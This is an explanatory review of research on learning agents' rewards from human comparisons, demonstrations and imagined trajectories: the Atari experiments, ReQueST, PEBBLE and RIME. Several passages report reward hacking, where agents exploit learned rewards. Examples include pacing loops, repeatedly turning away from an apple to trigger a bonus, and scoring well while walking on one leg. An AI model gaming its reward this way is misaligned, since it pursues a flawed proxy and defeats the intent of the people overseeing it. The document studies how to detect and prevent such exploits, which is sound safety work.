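The last two columns aren't a fair comparison, because the labels covered less than 1% of the agent's experience while the true reward covers all of it. The gap is widest in Seaquest, which the researchers attribute partly to their own set-up. They had replaced the breaks between games with a small penalty, and the agent still gained by staying under water and shooting enemies until it ran out of air. Comparisons also convey the size of a reward poorly. The label is the same whether a clip worth 10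 points loses to one worth 11 or one worth 100, so the reward model had trouble learning how much more the agent earns by bringing divers to the surface.

Demonstrations helped in the games that are hard to explore. Agents trained only on comparisons made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, and extra labels did not help them in Hero. In Q\*bert, agents with demonstrations and about 1,100 labels outperformed agents with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. A fifth of the recorded demonstrations, usually a single session, was enough for a significant improvement. All these agents used the same learning algorithm, which matters because the choice of algorithm alone makes a large difference. Without demonstrations, the new agent scored about 1,600 in Enduro and 3,000 in Beamrider, while the 2017 agent with synthetic labels scored about 0 and 10,000.

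The automatic labels helped in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. When points are rare, most pairs of clips contain none and end in a tie, so labels that favour the tester give the reward model differences to learn from. The labels did harm in Breakout, where the tester played poorly and never used the best strategy, tunnelling through the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it. The labels still recorded every clip of the tester's play as the better one.

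In Enduro, the demonstrations lowered the agents' scores from about 1,600, which was well above the tester's 641. The system never deletes demonstrations, and the imitation term keeps pushing the agent toward the tester's actions throughout training. Its margin of 1 is large compared with the learned reward, whose standard deviation is 0.05 per step, so a preference for a different action has to add up over many steps to outweigh it. A NeurIPS (2018) reviewer objected that poor demonstrations would keep pulling the policy in the wrong direction. Rohin Shah, writing in the *Alignment Newsletter*, was surprised that the method favours demonstrations over comparisons when the two conflict, because people are probably more reliable at judging play than at playing.

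Ibarz and colleagues tried phasing out the imitation term during training. Scores rose in Enduro but fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those two games, the agent therefore needed the demonstrations throughout training, not only to get a good start.

### A new agent on a frozen reward

A successful run doesn't show whether the reward model has learned the aim of the game or only enough to guide one particular agent. To find out, Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from the best run in each game, stopped updating it and trained a new agent on it from scratch for 50 million steps. The new agent's reward model had learned from 6,800 labels before the agent's first step, while the original agent had started with a reward model trained on only the first batch. If a reward model misleads only because it has had too little training, the new agent should have done better than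 the original.

The agent trained on a frozen reward model did not do significantly better in any of the nine games, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games, the predicted reward rose sharply during training while the game score plummeted.

Human error cannot explain this, because the labels were synthetic. The loss of early labels cannot explain it either, because this system keeps every label for the whole run, whereas the 2017 system kept only the latest 3,000. The new agents also did not train for longer than the original ones.

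The likely explanation is that the 6,800 labels came from one agent's play and so corrected only the errors that agent encountered. A new agent plays differently and encounters other errors, which go uncorrected because the reward model is frozen.

One such error is in the timing of rewards. The learned reward generally tracked the game score well over 1,000 steps but less closely over 25, and Ibarz and colleagues note that agents can exploit this in some games. Suppose the game gives a reward when the player touches a key, but the reward model gives it just before. The totals still agree for an agent that always goes on to take the key. But another agent can repeatedly approach the key and step back, collecting the learned reward each time without ever scoring a point. If the original agent never did this, none of the labels contradict the early reward.

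In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), a network learned to predict the reward for reaching a goal block in a small grid world. Its predictions closely matched the true reward on familiar data, but when the researchers deleted the block from the picture, it predicted the full reward of 1, as if the agent had just reached the goal. It had apparently learned to give the reward whenever the goal disappeared from view, which normally happens only when the agent stands on it. In a world with an object that destroys the goal, this reward would lead the agent to that object. The network learned from exact reward values, so this kind of error can occur even with much richer feedback than the comparisons Ibarz and colleagues used.

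The 2017 agents did badly when they received all their labels at the start, but those labels did not cover the behaviour the agents learned later. In the 2018 test, the labels covered a whole training run, from imitation to skilled play, and the finished reward model was still exploitable. At this scale, collecting labels from a full run first does not replace online labelling.

The evidence comes from only one reward model per game, and six games showed no comparable collapse. Each reward model was also a single network. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five networks in their two-room world, every new agent did at least as well as the original one, because averaging tended to lower the false high scores in the unlabelled room. They caution that what helps in such a small world may not help in larger tasks.

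A frozen reward can also work better for training new agents when people write more of it by hand. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) used synthetic comparisons to learn a correction to a flawed reward formula written by a person. New agents trained from scratch on the repaired reward performed almost optimally in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and glucose monitoring. When training ran much longer than it had during the repair, performance improved in the pandemic task but deteriorated in glucose monitoring. They therefore advise training a new agent for the same number of steps as during the repair, though this would not have prevented the Atari agents' failures.

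### Reward pits

Ibarz and colleagues also ran their system with human labels. The results were similar to those with synthetic labels in most games and better in Beamrider. They were clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, mainly because people tried to teach the agent.

The contractors had instructions to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, but they often preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. Rewarding progress towards a goal is called reward shaping, and it can speed up learning. Here it produced what the paper calls "reward pits", places where the agent repeated fruitless behaviour because the reward model kept rewarding it. In Montezuma's Revenge, people penalised deaths, which the game score ignores, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, people cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring,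 so dropping the ball sometimes increased the agent's reward, because play then restarted with an easy hit.

Praise for progress depends on what the agent could do before, but the reward model treats it as a fixed property of the behaviour. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) tested this dependence by asking people online to train a virtual dog. The researchers scripted the dog to behave badly, alright or well in the first two episodes, and then to start the final episode the same way for everyone. People tended to reward the dog's behaviour at that point if it had behaved badly before, and to punish it otherwise. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes more generally that any signal tied to the learner's current ability is closer to an advantage than to a fixed reward. An advantage measures how much better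 or worse an action is than some standard, such as the agent's usual behaviour.

Comparisons avoid only part of this problem by having people judge two clips against each other. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) argue in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that people choose the clip with the better decisions, not simply the one that collects more reward. If two cars each use two units of fuel but only one drives towards its destination, most people will prefer that one, although the standard preference model predicts an even split. The reward model then learns how far each action falls short of the best available one. This shortfall is safe to use as a reward if it is measured exactly, because the best action in every situation scores zero and no action scores higher.

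A learned version contains errors, and they can add up around a loop. Suppose an agent gains 0.10 for a step towards a door and loses 0.05 for a step back. Each pair of steps adds 0.05, so the agent can collect reward indefinitely by pacing in front of the door. Knox and colleagues tested how much loops matter, using synthetic preferences in 90 small grid worlds. They compared agents that maximised the learned scores over time with agents that took the highest-scoring action at each step. The two kinds of agent performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of these, the researchers could tell which would do better from whether the best loop had a positive total and whether the task called for finishing. Some of the Atari reward pits may have been loops of this kind, although nobody has checked.

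Later work tried to change the labellers. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) trained people to judge clips by a particular rule, and their choices came to follow it closely. The effect disappeared in a follow-up where people had to apply the rule to a task they had not trained on, perhaps because the work was too tiring. Changing only the wording of the question was easier but had a significant effect only in some settings. The Atari contractors' written instructions were therefore probably too weak to reliably change how they judged clips.

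### Mistakes, delays and temporary drops

Ibarz and colleagues also found that between 5% and 10% of the human labels were plain mistakes. The reward model assumes that 10% of answers are random, which allows for only a 5% error rate because half of random answers are right. When the researchers added mistakes at similar rates to synthetic labels, performance fell little in most games but dropped sharply in Montezuma's Revenge.

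Rare rewards probably explain this. Suppose only 50 of 1,000 pairs truly differ and the other 950 are ties. If people mistakenly pick a winner in 5% of the ties, they create about 48 false preferences, nearly as many as the true ones. Such mistakes also affect how far the synthetic results apply to human labellers. Another NeurIPS reviewer suspected that the synthetic labels simply helped the agent rebuild the game's own reward, which would be of little use for tasks that have no such reward.

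Even with online labels, performance sometimes dropped temporarily as the learned reward rose, especially when the labels were noisy. The agent had found a loophole in the reward model and exploited it until new labels corrected the model. Ibarz and colleagues saw reward hacking persist only when the reward model was frozen.

How long a drop lasts depends on how soon the annotator sees the behaviour. The system picks clips at random, and by the end of a run the schedule provides fewer than five new pairs per round. A trick that fills 1% of the agent's play would then appear in about one clip every ten rounds, or once in a million steps. A trick that takes over the agent's play appears in the next batch, so the most damaging tricks are corrected soonest. Human labels added more delay, because people labelled clips only about every six hours, and the agent played another twelve rounds in that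 time.

In a game, a temporary drop in performance only loses points. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), which reproduces the frozen-reward experiment, recommends online feedback to close loopholes but notes that it can only correct what the agent has already done. A robot may injure someone the first time it tries a behaviour that its reward model overrates, so it needs to learn about such behaviour without trying it.

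## Imagined behaviour, 2019: correcting the reward model before the agent acts

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced ReQueST, a method meant to close loopholes in the reward model before an agent could exploit them. ReQueST generates behaviour that no agent has tried, and a user judges it. The agent starts to act only when the user is satisfied with what the reward model has learned.

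### The procedure

1. Random policies explore the environment without the user. Their recordings train a model of the environment, which estimates how a run is likely to begin and what each action leads to.
2. The system uses this model to generate imagined trajectories, sequences of situations and actions that never took place.
3. The user labels each step of a trajectory good, neutral or unsafe.
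4. The system refits an ensemble of four networks to all the labels so far and goes back to step 2, until the user is satisfied.
5. The agent starts to act. It has no trained policy. Instead, it uses the environment model to look ahead, picks the plan with the highest learned reward, carries out the beginning and then plans again.

The reward model does not start from nothing, because the researchers first give it a few labelled demonstrations of mediocre play.

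The networks predict how likely each label is, and each label has a fixed reward. This fixes the reward's zero point, which comparisons leave open, but someone has to choose the values. In a navigation test, Reddy and colleagues set good to 1 and unsafe to −10. In a car-racing game, they used 10 and −1 so that the car would not drive too timidly. If the networks give a step a 20% chance of being good, 10% of being unsafe and 70% of being neutral, its predicted reward is −0.8 with the first values and +1.9 with the second.

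### Four kinds of query

To choose what to show the user, the system searches for the trajectory that maximises

J(trajectory) + λ log p(trajectory)

J measures how useful the labels would be, p is the trajectory's probability under the environment model, and λ sets how much realism counts. With λ at 0.1, a trajectory a thousand times less likely than another needs a J more than 0.69 higher (0.1 × ln 1000) to be chosen over it. With λ at 0, realism doesn't count. With λ at ∞, the paper's notation for the other extreme, the search controls only the actions, and the environment model fills in what follows.

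Ideally, J would measure how much the labels improve the final agent, but this is intractable to compute. Reddy and colleagues use four substitutes, and each produces its own trajectory in every round:

- highest uncertainty, where the four networks disagree most;
- highest predicted reward;
- lowest predicted reward;
- greatest novelty, meaning the largest distance from situations already labelled.

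The highest-reward query maximises the learned reward, so it tends to find behaviour that the reward model overrates, just as an agent would, but the result is only a picture shown to the user. If the user labels the picture neutral or unsafe, the learned reward for that behaviour falls before any agent can exploit it. The search can also cover situations that the current agent would not reach, and it was probably in such situations that the frozen Atari rewards misled new agents.

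Queries with the lowest predicted reward provide examples of danger, which ordinary recordings seldom contain. They can also correct scores that are too low, errors that clips of the agent's own play seldom reveal.

Novelty matters most early in training because it is the only one of the four measures that doesn't depend on the reward model. After a few labels, all four networks may extrapolate in the same wrong direction, so their agreement means little, and their highest and lowest scores are not much better than guesses. In a test with handwritten digits, Reddy and colleagues found that removing the novelty queries hurt when there were few labels but helped later, because by then these queries kept producing digits that looked like ones already labelled.

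### The navigation test

In the navigation task, a dot must reach a goal region in the lower left of a square and avoid a trap in the upper right. During training it starts in the lower left corner, so it rarely comes near the trap. In the final test it starts in the upper right corner and has to get around the trap to reach the goal.

The demonstrations showed neutral positions near the starting corner and good ones a little further up and to the right. Extrapolating from these, the reward model predicted even higher reward further in that direction, towards the trap. The first highest-reward queries appeared in the upper right corner, and the simulated user labelled them neutral. Later ones clustered inside the goal, and the lowest-reward queries inside the trap.

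The finished reward model correctly classified all the unsafe positions, and the agent never entered the trap. Reddy and colleagues compared this with two systems that could get feedback only on positions the agent visited during training. In one, the agent followed the learned reward, and in the other it moved at random. Neither system learned to classify any unsafe position correctly. Their agents fell into the trap 75% of the time and never completed the task.

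The researchers designed the test to strongly favour ReQueST, moving the starting point to create a large difference between training and testing. When they tested from the original corner instead, ReQueST did no better than the other two systems and sometimes did worse. The environment model was also a handwritten formula that added the chosen movement and some noise to the current position. Each query was a single step with λ at 0, so the search could put the dot anywhere on the map immediately, although an agent needs more than 140 steps to cross from corner to corner.

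A simpler system that asked about random points on the map also learned, though more slowly. Much of the advantage therefore came from being able to ask about any position, and choosing the queries well further reduced the number of labels needed. The labels came from a program that knew the true reward, so the test did not measure whether people can judge such queries. Each result also comes from only three runs.

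### Car racing and unrealistic queries

The car-racing game is a harder test, because the system must learn the environment model from images. Training and testing start from the same situations. ReQueST's agents earned more true reward than agents from the two systems that labelled only real driving. The clips in those systems were too alike and rarely showed the car leaving the road. Lowest-reward queries, which showed the car driving off the road as fast as possible, contributed most. ReQueST also clearly beat labelling random imagined drives, so the choice of query mattered more than it did on the map.

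The best level of realism varied between tasks. Navigation needed λ = 0, because no realistic single step from the starting corner could reach the trap. The digit test worked best with a moderate λ, which allowed somewhat unnatural digits. Car racing worked best with fully realistic queries. When the search could alter the images freely, it produced drives that nobody could interpret, even with a high λ, so the researchers made every imagined drive begin from a recorded situation. Unrealistic queries seem to help when the agent will later face situations missing from its training environment, provided the labeller can still tell what the queries show.

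Learning the environment model is also risky, because the random driving in step 1 leaves the road. The system has therefore moved the danger to an earlier stage. Reddy and colleagues argue that the same environment model can serve many later tasks, so the risky driving need not be repeated for each one, and that recordings of careful experts could replace random behaviour.

### Human labellers in a 3D arena

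*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, the follow-up by Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), used recordings provided by careful people. The agent sees a 3D arena in first person and has to eat three apples, one behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. In one version of the arena, the agent can fall off the edge.

Twenty contractors spent eight hours each exploring the arena, with instructions to go everywhere but never fall. Their 15,000 recordings trained the environment model. Training the reward model took another 10 hours of work, in which a contractor watched imagined clips and drew a curve showing how well the agent was doing at each moment. The first 500 clips came from random actions. Of the next 200, half were made to maximise the predicted reward and half to minimise it.

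The finished ReQueST agent ate two apples on average. An agent moving at random ate one and fell in about half of its runs. A conventional agent trained on the true reward ate all three, but it fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, and all of them were accidents that happened while contractors were exploring.

The researchers then deleted every recording that contained a fall, trained a new environment model and collected new curves. The resulting agent was about as safe as before, so the environment model did not need examples of the accident itself, at least in this arena. This is probably because the contractors were told to draw the lowest value as soon as the agent came too close to the edge. Some situations, however, go from safe to unsafe almost instantly. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding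 a porcelain cup high above a stone floor.

The good, neutral and unsafe labels used in 2019 worked badly here. An agent trained on them ate barely one apple, because only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten. With the curves, the reward model could learn from every approach to an apple.

The researchers also created a new loophole. A reward curve that rises near an apple rewards the agent for standing beside it, so they added a bonus of 100 whenever the predicted reward was high and then suddenly dropped, as it does when the apple disappears. The agent sometimes walked up to an apple, turned sharply away to make the prediction drop, then turned back and did it again. The search for high-reward clips could not have targeted this trick, because it maximised the learned reward without the bonus. To find such exploits in advance, the search has to use the same reward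 as the agent.

The user's satisfaction was also a weak test. In principle, people could have watched the agent in the learned environment and approved its behaviour there, but apples flickered in and out of view and long clips sometimes dissolved into a jumble of colours. Rahtz and colleagues instead chose the reward model's settings by how well the resulting agents did in the actual arena. They note that this would not be possible in a real-world task, where the method is meant to avoid such trials.

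### Rewards learned inside world models in 2026

Later papers usually call a learned environment model a world model. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) used human feedback to compare ReQueST with a new, quicker method in car racing. ReQueST needed more than three minutes to compute each 50-step clip, so its safest and best-scoring version made the user wait four hours in total. In the new method, the user drives inside the world model for five minutes, causing some accidents on purpose, and the system cuts the clips from these drives.

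The clips were more varied, and the agent drove somewhat better, although with ten test drives each the difference could be chance (p = 0.06). For the same amount of feedback time, comparing clips also produced better driving than labelling single steps. However, the person driving visits situations that seem important to them, and the procedure includes no search for behaviour that the reward model overrates. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest adding a few rounds of ReQueST's search afterwards, which would check for such behaviour.

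They also asked users whether each clip was safe. If only one clip was safe, the system recorded a preference of 1 for it. If both were safe, it recorded 0.75 for the one the user liked better. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a label of 0.75 fits best when the clips' totals differ by 1.1, whereas a label of 1 fits better the wider the gap. Safety therefore counts for more than speed, and the car spent less time on the grass but covered less of the track. Unlike Rahtz and colleagues, they recommend including past failures or controlled accidents in the world model's data.

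A world model can also be wrong in ways that labels for the reward model do not correct. Suppose it lets an imagined agent pass through a wall and reach the goal in three steps instead of seven. A user who judges success may prefer that clip, and the label then encourages a plan that cannot work. In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) propose asking which clip looks more realistic and using the answers to correct the world model itself. In mazes of 10 by 10 squares, 1,600 such labels raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 88% to 97%. A program gave the labels, and learning a world model from scratch this way took around a million labels. *Trusting Imagined Futures* (2026) describes a more direct check for robots, but it requires the robot to act, because each imagined video is paired with a record of the same actions carried out for real.

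*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) describes a method that needs no world model. A language model proposes a few measurable quantities, such as the number of critically ill patients and the strictness of a lockdown. The system then makes up totals for them, and a labeller chooses between the outcomes. Many of the combinations could never occur, but the system can still learn from the choices how to weigh one quantity against another. When a language model did the labelling from a realistic description of an insulin task, the learned reward's ranking of outcomes had a correlation of 0.85 with the true ranking, compared with 0.27 for a reward that a language model wrote directly. In one traffic task, the method did worse than the directly written reward. The researchers trained no agents on these rewards and have not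 yet tried the method with human labellers, who may struggle to judge impossible outcomes.

Where mistakes are harmless, it can help to try uncertain behaviour for real. The system in *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) plans in a world model with a bonus for uncertainty, carries out the plans and collects comparisons of what happened. On ten simulated robot-arm tasks with synthetic labels, its success rate averaged 76% over training, compared with 63% for a version that did not seek out uncertainty.

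## Simulated robots, 2021: exploring before the first label

ReQueST did not let the agent act until a user had judged imagined behaviour. PEBBLE, published by Lee and colleagues in 2021, lets the agent act from the first step but at first gives it no learned reward to exploit. The agent spends its first 10,000 steps, about ten runs of the task, looking for situations it has not met before, and the first comparison takes place after that. Demonstrations served a similar purpose for the Atari agents of 2018, but somebody had to record them.

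### A reward for novelty

During exploration a program computes the reward itself. It describes each situation, or state, as a list of numbers such as joint angles and speeds, and compares it with the states already in storage:

reward(s) = log(distance from s to its k-th nearest neighbour)

If the agent is somewhere it has often been, its k-th nearest neighbour is very close and the reward is low. A distance of 0.01 gives a reward of −4.6, 0.1 gives −2.3 and 1 gives 0. Each tenfold increase in distance adds 2.3, so a single extreme pose cannot get a vastly higher reward than everything else. The k-th neighbour is used instead of the first so that the reward doesn't depend on one chance neighbour.

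The formula comes from an estimate of entropy, which measures how evenly the agent spreads its time over the possible states. If k of N stored states lie within distance d of a point, the density there is roughly k/N divided by the volume of a ball of radius d. In a space with q dimensions, that volume grows as d to the power q, so minus the log density equals q log d plus a constant. Entropy is the average of minus the log density, so it rises and falls with the average log distance.

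No single behaviour can earn this reward for long, because repeating it fills the storage with near neighbours. This helps at the start of training, when an agent trained on a learned reward might settle into whatever behaviour an untrained network happens to score highly. But the novelty reward carries no information about the task, so a robot lying on its back in a new position earns as much as one that has just stood up.

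### What the first comparisons show

Exploration improves the first labels by changing which clips the teacher sees. Suppose a random policy moves the robot forward in 2% of clips. In about 4% of random pairs, only one clip will show forward movement, so a first batch of 140 comparisons contains five or six that are useful for learning about moving forward. If exploration raises the share of clips with forward movement to 30%, the share of useful comparisons rises to 42%, or about 59 of the 140.

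The number may matter less than the variety of the clips. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) describes a method that picks states for reward labelling from a fixed pool of recordings. It picks the first batch at random because its early reward model is too unreliable to guide the choice. Enlarging that batch from 64 labels to 200 or 400 barely changed how much feedback the method needed in total. But if the pool lacks the kind of situation the best policy depends on, no choice of labels can make up for it.

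PEBBLE's exploration also teaches the policy to move the body before it has a task, and fills the storage with experience that the agent can learn from later. Lee and colleagues credit the improvement mainly to the more varied clips, but their experiments don't separate the three effects.

### Relabelling stored experience

Unlike the 2017 agents, PEBBLE stores its experience and learns from it many times, using the soft actor-critic (SAC) algorithm. The stored rewards go out of date when the reward model changes.

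Suppose the reward model scores one stored step +1, and the next batch of labels changes the score to −1. This is the largest possible change, because PEBBLE limits every score to between −1 and 1. The value function learns to match a target equal to the step's reward plus 0.99 times the estimated value of what follows. If that estimate is 50, the correct target is −1 + 49.5 = 48.5, but the old score gives 1 + 49.5 = 50.5.

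An error of 2 in a single reward is small, but it accumulates if the agent repeats the behaviour, because each value estimate feeds into the one before it. A behaviour that earns −1 at every step is worth −1/(1 − 0.99), or −100. If all the stored labels are stale, the value function estimates +100 instead. If only some are stale, the estimate settles near the average of the two values, weighted by their shares. That is about +80 when 90% of the labels are stale, and about +20 when 60% are.

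If the agent could instead do something worth +20, it would keep preferring the bad behaviour until the stale share fell to 60%. With 10,000 stale copies in storage, it would have to repeat the bad behaviour about 6,700 more times, with correct labels, before the two options looked equal.

PEBBLE avoids this by relabelling every stored step with new rewards after each update to the reward model. Ibarz and colleagues had earlier achieved the same result by scoring each batch when the agent drew it from storage. The value function still needs some training to correct its old estimate, but it can train on stored steps, without any more bad behaviour. Relabelling also replaces the novelty rewards from the exploration phase with learned ones, so the agent can use those steps to learn the task.

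### Results over ten runs

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE on three simulated robots: the two-legged Walker, the running Cheetah and the four-legged Quadruped. The labels were synthetic and free of errors. For comparison, they rebuilt the 2017 method around a newer learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), and called the result Preference PPO. They benchmarked each system against the same learning algorithm trained on the true reward.

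Over ten runs per task, PEBBLE with 1,400 labels matched SAC trained on the true reward. Preference PPO performed worse than PPO trained on the true reward, even with 2,100 labels. People needed three to five seconds per comparison in 2017, and at that rate 1,400 labels would take between one and two hours.

PEBBLE also matched its benchmark on six tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer or pressing a button. These tasks took far more labels, with budgets from 2,500 to 50,000. Fifty thousand comparisons would take a person at least 40 hours, so the result on the harder arm tasks depends on having a program give the labels.

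The two systems differ in several ways, so Lee and colleagues also added PEBBLE's parts one at a time on Quadruped, with 1,400 labels and ten runs. Relabelling improved performance significantly, and then adding exploration made the agent learn faster and finish at a higher level. They report this for only one task, as learning curves without numerical results. Adding exploration to Preference PPO also improved its performance on Quadruped and Walker, which gives some support to the finding that exploration helps.

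On Walker and Cheetah, the agent received 140 labels every 20,000 steps, so the budget of 1,400 ran out after about 200,000 steps. Any later training used a frozen reward, but the agents still matched their benchmarks. The frozen Atari rewards had failed with new agents, whereas here the same agent continued from behaviour that the labels already covered.

The researchers also labelled some clips themselves. They taught the hopping robot a backflip with 50 comparisons, down from about 900 in 2017. They also found that Walker, trained on the benchmark's reward formula, got top scores while walking on one leg. With 200 human comparisons, it learned to walk on both. A synthetic teacher based on that formula would have rated the one-legged walk highly, so "matching the true reward" in these experiments means matching a formula that an agent can exploit.

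Later work usually builds on PEBBLE. *PRIMT* (2025), for example, uses it as the base for every method it compares. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025) uses the same novelty reward for drones, on the grounds that nothing else can guide the policy before the reward model is trained.

### Teachers that make mistakes

A program that never errs is a generous substitute for a person. For their benchmark *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues therefore defined six simulated teachers.

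| Teacher | How it labels a pair of clips |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with more true reward |
| Stoc | Picks at random, with the Bradley–Terry probabilities |
| Mistake | Reverses the correct answer 10% of the time |
| Skip | Discards the pair if both clips earn very little |
| Equal | Records a tie if the two totals are close |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of the clip |

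For Skip and Equal, the threshold is a tenth of the current policy's average reward per clip, so it rises as the agent improves. The Myopic teacher multiplies the weight of each step by 0.9 for every step that follows it, so in a clip of 50 steps, the last ten carry about 65% of the total weight.

The benchmark divides each agent's true return by that of an agent trained on the true reward. Both PEBBLE and Preference PPO got an exploration phase, so this comparison doesn't measure the effect of exploration. PEBBLE still did better in most tasks, with the largest gains on the robot arm.

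On Quadruped, the Skip and Equal teachers were more useful than the Oracle, likely because the Oracle picks a winner even when two clips are almost equally good, which teaches the reward model to give different scores to clips that deserve the same one. Such labels would be common early in training, when most clips are equally poor.

Wrong labels did the most damage. Both systems often performed poorly with the Mistake and Stoc teachers. When Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE on Walker, the 2017 remedy of assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time brought only marginal gains. Similar error rates had done little harm in most of the 2018 Atari games, but those agents learned from 6,800 labels, while the Walker agent in this test learned from 500.

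### The switch to the learned reward

Exploration only delays the agent's exposure to an immature reward model. After 10,000 steps, the novelty reward ends and the agent starts to follow a reward model trained on a single batch of labels.

PEBBLE keeps the policy from the exploration phase but resets the value function, because its estimates measured novelty rather than success at the task. The policy is then trained using an untrained value function, which itself learns from a barely trained reward model. *RIME* reports that performance drops sharply at this point on Walker and Quadruped when 30% of the labels are wrong, and that the agent loses much of what it gained from exploring. The paper also proves that if the learned reward is wrong by δ per step on average, the value estimates can be wrong by up to δ/(1 − 0.99), or 100δ, on average, where 0.99 is the discount factor.

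The reward model's errors at this stage depend partly on its random starting weights, as Verma and Kambhampati found when they ran PEBBLE on small grids. The starting scores also affect the labels. If the agent is drawn to behavior that scores high by chance, the two clips in many of the first pairs look nearly the same, and the teacher has little basis for choosing between them.

Their remedy evens out the starting scores before the first label, using states from the exploration phase. Scores were less even for squares the agent had not visited, so here too the benefit depends on how widely the agent explored. Setting all the network's weights to zero also gives every state the same score, but those agents performed poorly, possibly because a network with only zero weights is hard to train.

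*RIME* instead trains the reward model to predict the novelty reward, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, so at the switch the learned reward is close to the one the agent was already pursuing. The value function remains roughly correct, so the system can keep it. The first labels then adjust a reward that the agent has already learned to earn, whereas in PEBBLE they adjust a random one. However, the reward model starts out rewarding novelty, which the labels must correct wherever novelty and the task conflict.

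### Filtering suspect labels

In *RIME*, the warm start also supports a filter for wrong labels. The filter compares each label with the reward model's prediction and measures the mismatch as −ln P, where P is the probability the reward model gave the labelled winner.

To set a threshold, suppose that the loss on correct labels never exceeds ρ. The reward model then gives the right answer a probability of at least e^(−ρ), and the wrong answer at most 1 − e^(−ρ). A wrong label must therefore have a mismatch of at least −ln(1 − e^(−ρ)), which is close to −ln ρ + ρ/2. With ρ at 0.5, this is about 0.94, so the filter would reject any label to which the reward model gave a probability below 0.39. Correct labels on unfamiliar behaviour can also have a large mismatch, so the program adds an allowance to the threshold based on how much the mismatches vary. This allowance is large at first and shrinks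 later.

The program reverses the most surprising labels instead of discarding them. These are labels with a mismatch above 3 ln 10 (about 6.9), where the reward model assigned the labelled winner a probability below one in a thousand.

Such a filter is risky early in training because it checks the teacher's labels against an immature reward model. Total scores need to differ by only 6.9, or 0.14 per step in clips of 50 steps, to produce a probability of one in a thousand. If the reward model overrates a clip by that much and the person rightly prefers the other one, the program may reverse the label that would have corrected the error. *RIME* acknowledges that wrong selections accumulate and offers the warm start as protection.

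The ablation supports this on Walker. The table shows average true returns for Walker and success rates for button pressing, each over five runs.

| Version | Walker, 10% wrong | Walker, 30% wrong | Button, 10% wrong | Button, 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 749 | 431 | 93% | 22% |
| Warm start only | 821 | 483 | 93% | 26% |
| Filter and reversal only | 688 | 457 | 97% | 65% |
| All of *RIME* | 909 | 741 | 100% | 80% |

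On Walker, the filter helped little without the warm start and may have done harm with 10% wrong labels, though the runs varied too much to be sure. Adding the warm start raised the return by more than 200 points at both error rates. On the button task, most of the benefit came from the filter. Walker had only 500 or 1,000 labels, compared with 10,000 or 20,000 for the button task, so the reward model's initial state seems to matter most when labels are scarce. The runs with 30% wrong labels had twice as many labels as those with 10%, so comparing the columns understates the harm of the extra wrong labels.

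Across five error rates and ten runs, *RIME* averaged 416 on Quadruped, compared with 209 for PEBBLE, and 86% on the button task, compared with 50%. The two did equally well on Cheetah. PEBBLE outperformed systems designed to need fewer labels. One of them, *SURF* (2022), lets the reward model label extra pairs when its prediction is very confident, and it averaged 211 on Walker, compared with 692 for PEBBLE. Wrong labels probably spread further when a reward model trained on them produces more labels. Another, *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), keeps rewarding exploration where the learned reward is uncertain, and it averaged 584 on Walker.

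All these figures come from synthetic labels. In a test with people, five students with no background in robotics taught the hopping robot to do backflips, using 100 comparisons each. They labelled clips from *RIME* and PEBBLE in mixed order without knowing which was which. *RIME* learned to do several backflips in a row and clearly outperformed PEBBLE. Nearly 40% of the students' answers disagreed with a reward formula written by experts. *RIME* counts these disagreements as errors, but some may have been differences in taste, as with the handwritten backflip reward of 2017.

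### Starting from an existing reward

Ten runs of aimless movement are easy to do in simulation, but on a real robot they take time and may break something. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) keeps an exploration phase on the grounds that its experiments are simulated. A robot that starts with rough information about its task could skip this phase.

Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, start with a reward that exists before training, such as the negative distance between the robot's hand and the object. The full reward is this prior plus a learned correction:

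reward = prior + correction

The correction is a neural network with outputs between −1 and 1, trained on comparisons in the usual way. The agent has a sensible goal from its first step, so the people judging its clips see it attempting the task.

When the prior was zero everywhere, the agent at first lagged behind PEBBLE, which Cao and colleagues attribute to the agent's lack of an exploration phase. This also suggests that exploration helps, though in this test it only gave PEBBLE an earlier start, since the agent without it did not fail permanently. Even with a reversed prior, which rewarded the opposite of progress, the agent reached full success on the button task. The correction network receives the prior's value as an input, so it can learn from the labels that a low value is good.

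A useful prior also made the agent less dependent on the number of labels in each batch. With five labels per batch instead of 50, PEBBLE's success rate on the arm tasks fell below 60%, while agents with a prior written by hand or by a language model stayed at 85% or more. Five volunteers then gave 400 comparisons on a window-opening task, and the agent with a prior again learned faster than PEBBLE. However, the volunteers were shown each clip's total reward as a guide, so their labels were not purely their own judgments.

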